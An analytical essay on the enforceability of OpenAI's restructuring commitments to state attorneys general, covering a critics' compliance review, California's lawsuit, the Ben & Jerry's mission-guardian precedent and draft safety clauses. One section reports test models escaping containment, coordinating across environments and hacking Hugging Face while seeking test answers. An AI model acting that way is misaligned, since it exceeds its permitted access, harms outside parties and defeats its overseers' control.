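The Foundation's duty to disclose every material fact strengthens the notice term. If it omits one, the notice doesn't count as filed and the 21 days don't start. But an attorney general who opposes a complete proposal still has to persuade a judge to stop it.

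The limit on experts is a bigger weakness. California can charge the Foundation for a banker to value a merger, but this term does not let it charge for a computer security specialist to investigate an accident. Safety problems are more likely than mergers to need outside expertise, because a state attorney general's office has few people who could assess how an AI lab contains its models.

Delaware put its conditions in a Statement of No Objection. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, they match California's almost paragraph for paragraph, including those on notice, meetings and experts, but omit the promise to stay in California. Delaware's own advantage is that its law governs the duties of both boards. When Jennings announced the deal, she told reporters that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

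Not For Private Gain describes the scheduled meetings as a practical improvement. Before the restructuring, the attorneys general could ask questions at any time but had no regular schedule for doing so. Now they have regular meetings and can also enforce specific promises. However, the Foundation manages less of the business than the old nonprofit did, so the states' authority over charities covers fewer decisions.

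### A contract with no stated penalty

The memorandum does not specify what happens if OpenAI breaks it. A court could enforce the definite promises by ordering the Foundation, for example, to appoint a missing director or hand over a contract, and could punish a refusal as contempt.

Damages make less sense, because the people of California would struggle to show a financial loss from a late report or an ill-considered safety decision. Taking money from the Foundation would also deplete the charity that the attorney general is supposed to protect. A penalty on the company would reduce the value of the Foundation's stake. That stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

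The most drastic remedy would be to reopen the restructuring. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and omitted nothing material, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that the condition had not been met. However, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone, and a judge would hesitate to undo a transaction that so many investors had relied on. The threat of reopening the restructuring is more useful for getting OpenAI to negotiate again.

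The memorandum's wording also makes it harder to enforce, because it calls its terms "Representations" and some of them describe the new structure rather than promise future behavior. Paragraph 8 states that the company's certificate "contains a provision" requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. If the directors ignored that provision, OpenAI could reply that paragraph 8 was still true because the certificate still contained it. The attorney general would have a good answer, since the parties "agreed" to these terms and a mission-only rule is pointless if directors need not follow it. But a promise that the directors would comply would have avoided the argument.

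No one can force an attorney general to sue, and California had economic reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. According to the memorandum's opening pages, the company provides thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside its promises about charitable assets and safety.

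### The critics' review

Two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, published a point-by-point review of the agreements in September 2026 as part of the Not For Private Gain campaign. They had campaigned against the restructuring and call it "a major loss for the public", so they had no motive to flatter OpenAI. They assessed 20 commitments:

| Finding | Number | Examples |
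|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters, publication of the OpenAI Charter |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general, training for directors who serve on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Company board committees made up only of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only clause, resources for the Foundation, a majority of independent directors |
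| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation, the annual mission report |

Not For Private Gain found no definite breach, but it had very little evidence. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that nobody outside OpenAI and the two offices can check. The attorneys general may know much more than their critics, since they can see the SSC's contract with the company and meet its executives.

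The three suspected breaches would also be hard to prove under the memorandum's wording. The certificate does contain the mission-only clause. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it "reasonably requires", so if the Foundation never asked for safety staff, the Foundation may be at fault. The memorandum lets the company's board decide which of its members are independent. Sam Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. The review objects to other directors' commercial ties, but a court would have to find that the board could not reasonably call them independent.

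OpenAI has described its compliance in scattered announcements and in testimony by the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, about delayed models. It has also said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the July incident. None of this addresses the review's complaint that the committee appears to lack staff.

The Foundation has since met one of the two outstanding deadlines by appointing Paul Christiano as the second director who serves only on its board. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the mission report. The memorandum requires public reports "at least annually" but gives no date, so the natural reading is that the first was due by October 28, 2026, a year after the restructuring. An attorney general could easily enforce this promise, because it is easy to check whether the report exists. A thin report would be harder to challenge, since it need only "demonstrate"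 progress toward the mission.

A separate coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has urged Bonta to use a more traditional part of charity law. In May 2026 it accused OpenAI of self-dealing over its business with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and others at OpenAI held shares, ArcaMax reported. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and dates it to about two months after the memorandum. California law requires special approval when a charity makes a deal in which its directors have a material financial interest. OpenAI could answer that the business, not the charity, buys the chips. But the self-dealing claim depends on share registers and approval records, which are much easier to examine than directors' thoughts.

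### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had told the models to practice hacking, but not to leave the test or attack an outside company, as KQED explains. By OpenAI's account, the models were looking for the test's answers. Hundreds of copies took part over about two and a half days, and Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

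Staff had seen warning signs for two months. Not For Private Gain drew the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

- In May a team noticed that models working in separate environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant.
- On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4 the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.
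- One of OpenAI's monitoring systems, which checks models' written reasoning, did not run on the tests.

The mission-only clause should apply to decisions like these, because they concerned only safety. The review suggests that the incident may show a breach. An attorney general might try to prove that OpenAI's directors had weighed something other than the mission.

The state would first have to find a decision made by the directors, because the clause does not bind the employees who appear to have made the choices in the sequence. The public does not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. If it had not, its members had no chance to weigh profit or anything else. The attorney general might then argue that they should have insisted on hearing such news, but that would be a claim of poor supervision.

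If the board had approved the restart on July 7, its reasons could still be disputed. The directors could say that testing served the mission because a company has to learn what a model can do before releasing it.

Carelessness alone would not breach a rule about directors' reasons, so the state would have to prove gross negligence under the duty of care. That would be easier after a second incident. Directors could perhaps say that they did not know before July how badly the tests were contained. If they later allowed similar tests without asking what had changed, the state could show that they had ignored a warning.

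*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three resolve tensions in favor of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. The July incident fits that view but does not establish it. Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organizations' systems during tests, and neither company is controlled by a charity or has a mission-only clause. Commercial pressure could explain this pattern, but so could engineers across the industry underestimating what their models can do. To prove a breach of the clause, an attorney general would have to rule out that kind of misjudgment.

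### California's lawsuit

Most of the states that reacted to the incident do not supervise OpenAI's charity. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it met their conditions. Alabama then opened its own investigation under its consumer protection laws. OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI published the report on August 26.

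California investigated too. Bonta announced in the fall that he had served a subpoena, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He sued on November 16, according to Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The defendants are the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the company must answer directly even though it never signed the memorandum.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers a community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to abate, or remove, the danger.

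Neither law requires California to show what OpenAI's directors were thinking. To prove deception, the state can compare the company's public statements with what happened. It alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight, but that its staff ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. To prove a nuisance, the state can point to the danger itself. OpenAI could lose both claims even if every director had considered only humanity's interests. In the complaint's title, California also seeks civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide.

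The allegations extend beyond one weekend in July. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its models more than 80 times during testing, and the state blames a culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The alleged culture resembles what the mission-only clause forbids, although a company's culture is not the same as its directors' reasons. If the case produces internal messages about why testing continued, Bonta could use them in a later claim about the mission.

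California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is true, OpenAI may have broken paragraph 18 of the memorandum, which requires it to give the attorney general "timely information about its operations". OpenAI could argue that the paragraph covers only information needed for the scheduled meetings. Still, a judge could decide whether OpenAI broke the paragraph from its text and the number of documents the company produced, without having to determine what any director believed.

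In early December the case was only weeks old and the allegations were still unproven. If California wins, the court could supervise how OpenAI tests its models. When Musk asked for something similar, OpenAI objected that a judge would be taking over the attorneys general's role. It cannot make that objection here because California is the plaintiff. In a nuisance case, the court would also be deciding whether the tests endanger other people, which is closer to what courts usually decide than whether the tests benefit humanity.

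### Whether the rights would survive a public offering

OpenAI's finance chief has told employees that the company will be public in 2027 or sooner. In the spring of 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the memorandum before the company goes public. One of the group's members called the unresolved questions "a potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors", according to the Economic Security Project. A public offering would give both states back some of the bargaining power they had in 2025, since a company selling shares wants to settle its disputes with regulators first.

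The memorandum has no provision that ends it when OpenAI lists its shares. The Foundation would still appoint the company's directors, and the company would need its written approval to create new shares that vote on directors. The SSC's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company, which a sale of stock does not by itself change. Not For Private Gain has nevertheless asked OpenAI to confirm that both rights would continue.

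Selling new shares would weaken the Foundation in one respect, by making it easier for other stockholders to remove a company director without its support. When the Foundation owned 26% of the company, they needed about 90% of the other shares to do this, assuming votes matched ownership. Not For Private Gain calculates that the March 2026 investment may have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, which would lower the requirement to about 86%. A large public offering would lower the requirement further.

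The larger risk is that the Foundation could give up its Class N shares. It can appoint the company's directors and veto changes to the mission only while it holds them, and the memorandum leaves the decision to the Foundation's board, most of whose members also serve the company. Investors might offer a great deal of money for ordinary voting rights, and the Foundation's board could say that the money would do more for humanity than its control had. The memorandum's list of events that require notice does not include giving up the shares, but a court would probably treat it as a change of control, and the attorney general would then have 21 days to ask a judge to stop it.

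## Ben & Jerry's and the case against binding mission clauses

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that a named group of people, independent of Unilever, could go to court to defend the company's mission. Most AI developers' mission clauses provide for no such group. The group sued Unilever twice, and by early 2026 none of its members remained on the Ben & Jerry's board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the arrangement as the only precedent for those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and treats it as a warning to investors.

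### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. By 1999 the company's stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever became the only stockholder, but to get the deal it signed agreements that divided control of the company. Unilever would appoint the chief executive, who would run finances and operations. An independent board would have "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand.

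Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could have one of them removed.

The board's strongest power was to stop the chief executive from licensing or using the Ben & Jerry's name in any way that a majority of directors reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity". The merger agreement also forbade Unilever to prevent the board from doing its job, and it entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction against a breach. These were contract rights, so the directors did not need to own shares to enforce them, and they sued in the company's name.

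The mission itself was less precise. The documents listed eleven priorities, including sustainability, support for nonprofits and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. The board was to work with the chief executive to make these part of the business. The mission could evolve as long as it stayed consistent with the company's history. The articles of incorporation, Vermont's equivalent of a certificate, described it as both "progressive" and "nonpartisan".

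The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades. The board says that it objected in 2008 when the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the plant open.

### Two lawsuits and an empty board

The open break came in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli partner's license because selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory was inconsistent with its values. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. The partner, Avi Zinger, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently handing him the business in Israel and the territories, along with the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the trademarks.

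The board sued Unilever for control of the trademark in July 2022, after the transfer had closed, and claimed that the transfer breached both the merger and the shareholders' agreements. The directors asked for an injunction, but the transfer stood, and they settled that December. In the settlement, Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective, an obligation the parties later set at $2 million a year for at least ten years. It also promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, with Unilever's consent.

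That settlement led to the second lawsuit, in November 2024. Mittal had picked groups that Fried and Reiter describe as supporters of the campaign to boycott Israel, and Unilever had refused to consent to them. An arbitrator found Unilever's first refusal reasonable. The board claimed that Unilever had also failed to pay the almond farmers, blocked four attempts to speak about Israel on social media, and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims.

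In late 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a retroactive nine-year term limit, which disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, which left only the two company appointees on the board. The former directors asked the court for permission to challenge the new bylaws.

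On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major portions of Ben & Jerry's suit against Unilever (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, 2026). Claims about payments and governance survived, and Magnum replaced Unilever in the case (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). Ben Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). In September, Magnum accused Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

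The owner also controlled the funding of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company. The foundation lost that funding in June 2025 after Unilever accused its trustees of resisting an audit. A year later the charity said that its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing funds, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026).

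### The argument of Fried and Reiter

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, write about "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose guardians are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration that arose from one of the conflicts the paper covers.

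Fried and Reiter argue that a profit-seeking company can give its managers incentives by paying them in stock and dismissing them if they fail. Nobody can write a similar contract for "benefit humanity", because the goal is too open-ended to measure. Investors also cannot dismiss the mission's guardians, so nothing corrects a guardian who misjudges what the mission requires. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "agents without principals".

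Most critics worry that guardians will do too little, because the company needs money and its staff own shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes that case about OpenAI. Fried and Reiter accept the danger but add that guardians may do too much. If guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement has worked as intended. Fried and Reiter use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the chance that guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which would be a clear failure.

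Fried and Reiter find both kinds of harm in the Israeli dispute. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the company lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period. Meanwhile, Zinger, whose license the directors had wanted to end, became the permanent owner of the business.

They see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The dismissal nearly wiped out the investors and ended with Altman back in charge and safety-minded researchers eventually leaving to start competing companies. When a senior executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

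Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk seem to be counterexamples, since they have done well for decades under the control of a charitable trust and a foundation. Fried and Reiter answer that those controllers mainly want money. The Hershey trust supports a school with its income, so its trustees want what other stockholders want. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit must prevent harm even when causing it would be profitable, and in safety decisions the company's own directors may consider only the mission.

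Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust's power. They expect this "kill switch" to keep trustees from going too far. They also think investors would hesitate to use it if humanity really were in danger, partly for fear of public criticism.

In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) predicts that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, noting that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, researchers who both left OpenAI, did not adopt guardians at their new companies. Gioino also tells regulators not to rely on guardians at one or two developers, since competitors without them will build whatever those developers refuse to.

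Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon, because new people hold the board seats, rivals have caught up, and the nonprofit gains from the company's profits. They worry about who will hold those seats in twenty years, because nobody in 2000 imagined that Ben & Jerry's directors would fight the company's owner over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

### The same history with a different lesson

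The evidence of harm to investors is weaker than it appears from the totals. Unilever published disappointing financial results around the time of the announcement, so the fall in its market value had at least two causes. Fried and Reiter also count the resignation of Unilever's chief executive among the events of the dispute, but the headline of the news report they cite for it mentions a failed deal with the drugmaker GSK.

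The claim that the guardians achieved the opposite of their mission depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Zinger would probably have renewed his license and kept selling ice cream in the territories. The directors made his position permanent, which was worse for them, but they did not cause sales that would otherwise have stopped. If OpenAI's board had never dismissed Altman, he would have stayed in charge, and some of the researchers might have left anyway. Both boards failed, but that does not mean they made things worse.

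*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an earlier law review article, reached nearly the opposite diagnosis of Ben & Jerry's. It argued that a subsidiary with a social purpose is exposed to an "unchecked parent corporation", and that parents should owe it legal duties similar to fiduciary duties. On this view, the mission failed because its guardians had too little power. Several events support this reading. Unilever appointed the chief executive, transferred the Israeli business without the board's agreement and stopped the charity's funding, and its successor rewrote the bylaws.

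A count of public crises also leaves out the times when guardians succeeded quietly. Ben & Jerry's directors went two decades without an open conflict and may have saved a factory. OpenAI's safety committee formally asked to delay models twice and met no resistance. Fried and Reiter concede that such arrangements might work indefinitely, and that they have seen only two companies whose investors could not remove the guardians.

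Their confidence in the kill switch is harder to accept. When someone has to decide whether to use it, people usually disagree about whether the model is dangerous, and this safeguard leaves that judgment to those who would lose money by being cautious.

Still, Fried and Reiter identify a real problem with giving guardians a broad mandate. They argue that the boycott did not fit the mission Ben & Jerry's directors had promised to preserve, since none of the eleven priorities concerned foreign policy and the articles included the word "nonpartisan". If they are right, the directors could stretch their authority because its terms were vague. This supports defining a guardian's powers narrowly, but does not count against a clause that forbids a specific act.

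### Promising less when the promise binds

Another objection, this one to specific clauses, is that a company has reason to promise less when it knows it can be punished for breaking a promise. OpenAI offers a rare test of this because it has published two documents about the same dangers, only one of which was written to be enforced.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for models that could cause severe harm, is voluntary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with European rules and with California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

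Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. Three of the contrasts are especially relevant to a dangerous model:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the most dangerous level during development | OpenAI stops developing it further | OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
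| Models in use only inside the company | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |

The difference in the first row matters because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the voluntary policy requires safeguards during development for systems with "Critical" capability, and before deployment for those at the lower "High" level. The enforceable document mostly covers models OpenAI has released to outsiders.

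OpenAI wrote the newer document to meet "baseline legal requirements", and said in its announcement that the older policy includes practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). As the objection predicts, the company kept its more ambitious commitments in the older policy, where a breach carries no penalty under SB 53.

But under the law, the enforceable document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. The voluntary policy does not cover persuasion, which OpenAI had decided to handle elsewhere, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI kept the voluntary policy alongside the new document, so the threat of penalties did not make it withdraw its broader promises.

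Those broader promises were not very dependable either. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had said it would update the voluntary policy before any model reached a critical level. OpenAI then designated its model Astra as having critical hacking abilities while the 2025 text was still in force. It did pause some of Astra's training and testing. On August 18 it announced it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A modest promise with a penalty for breaking it may protect the public more than an ambitious one the company can revise after the danger arrives.

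Even an unambitious document can contain a checkable statement. The enforceable framework includes the security measure "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models run in closed environments with limited outside connections. After the July incident, an attorney general could ask whether that was true of the tests. OpenAI could answer that it had built the closed environment and the models broke out of it.

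OpenAI chose most of the wording itself. Its legal department oversees changes to the enforceable framework, and the nonprofit's safety committee receives important changes "for oversight". A developer that writes its own binding rules will tend to do only what the law requires. The attorneys general, by contrast, got the mission-only clause by bargaining for it.

### A purpose clause rewritten in four steps

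A typical purpose clause might read, "The company's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity." In a Delaware public benefit corporation, directors could cite it to defend either releasing a dangerous model or holding it back. A drafter who wanted to bind them could begin by adding an act:

> The company shall not release a new model, or use it for work inside the company, until an outside laboratory has reported in writing that the model passed the tests in Schedule A.

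Now a plaintiff only has to show no passing report existed. The words about work inside the company cover a gap in OpenAI's enforceable framework. This addition invites the objection about smaller promises, because the company will want easy tests in Schedule A, and even good tests will become outdated. The laboratory could revise the schedule every six months, since Delaware law allows a certificate to depend on an outside body's decisions. Investors would then complain that a laboratory could block the company's products by changing a test.

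The next sentences say who must act:

> The chief executive shall give the report to every director. No officer or employee may release or deploy the model until the board has confirmed in writing that it received the report.

At OpenAI, the mission-only clause binds directors but not the staff who make most safety decisions. This wording binds both, and managers cannot later say that the decision belonged to someone else. Under Ben & Jerry's documents, the board and the chief executive were supposed to work together, and in 2021 each issued a statement on the company's behalf. But this wording slows decisions. Fried told Gioino that needing approval from a mission's guardians can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Capable people may also refuse a job that exposes them to lawsuits, so the drafter could limit the remedy to an injunction and exclude personal damages.

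Someone must also be willing and able to sue:

> The Model Safety Trust shall hold one share with no right to dividends, and may sue to stop a breach. The company shall send the trust every laboratory report and, within three days, a report of any serious safety incident. The company shall pay five years of the trust's costs in advance.

The share makes the trust a stockholder, and a separate contract with the company would also give it a direct claim. Because the clause forbids an act and requires no balancing of interests, the 2% ownership test for suits over balancing should not apply. The trust would learn about a breach without relying on press reports or the goodwill of managers. Paying the trust in advance would let it hire the staff that OpenAI's safety committee appears to lack, and would prevent the company from doing what Unilever did to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

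Fried and Reiter's objection applies here because the trustees would answer to nobody. The clause limits the damage by giving them authority over only one question, whether the company has a passing report. They could not dismiss the chief executive or take a position on a foreign conflict. They might still threaten a lawsuit to get money for a favorite cause, so the contract should forbid them to accept anything in a settlement except compliance and legal costs.

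The last addition protects the others:

> Nobody may change this clause, Schedule A, or the rules on the trust's members, powers and funding without the trust's written consent, except that the laboratory may revise Schedule A.

Without this sentence, the board and the stockholders could delete the whole clause. The reference to the trust's members is just as important, because Magnum was able to empty the seats on Ben & Jerry's board with a new term limit and a code of conduct, without abolishing the board's duties.

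The sentence also removes the kill switch, so investors could not get rid of trustees who became unreasonable. This makes it the most objectionable of the four to Fried and Reiter. If competitors released similar models without testing them, the company could lose its customers while the public gained little safety.

One compromise would let a large majority of stockholders replace the trustees with people nominated by an outside scientific body, but not delete the mission clause. Investors could then remove a trustee who had taken up a private cause, but they would still have no remedy if the clause itself turned out to be a mistake. To allow for that, the drafter would have to include a procedure for dropping it, which a future board could also use when the clause was merely expensive to follow.
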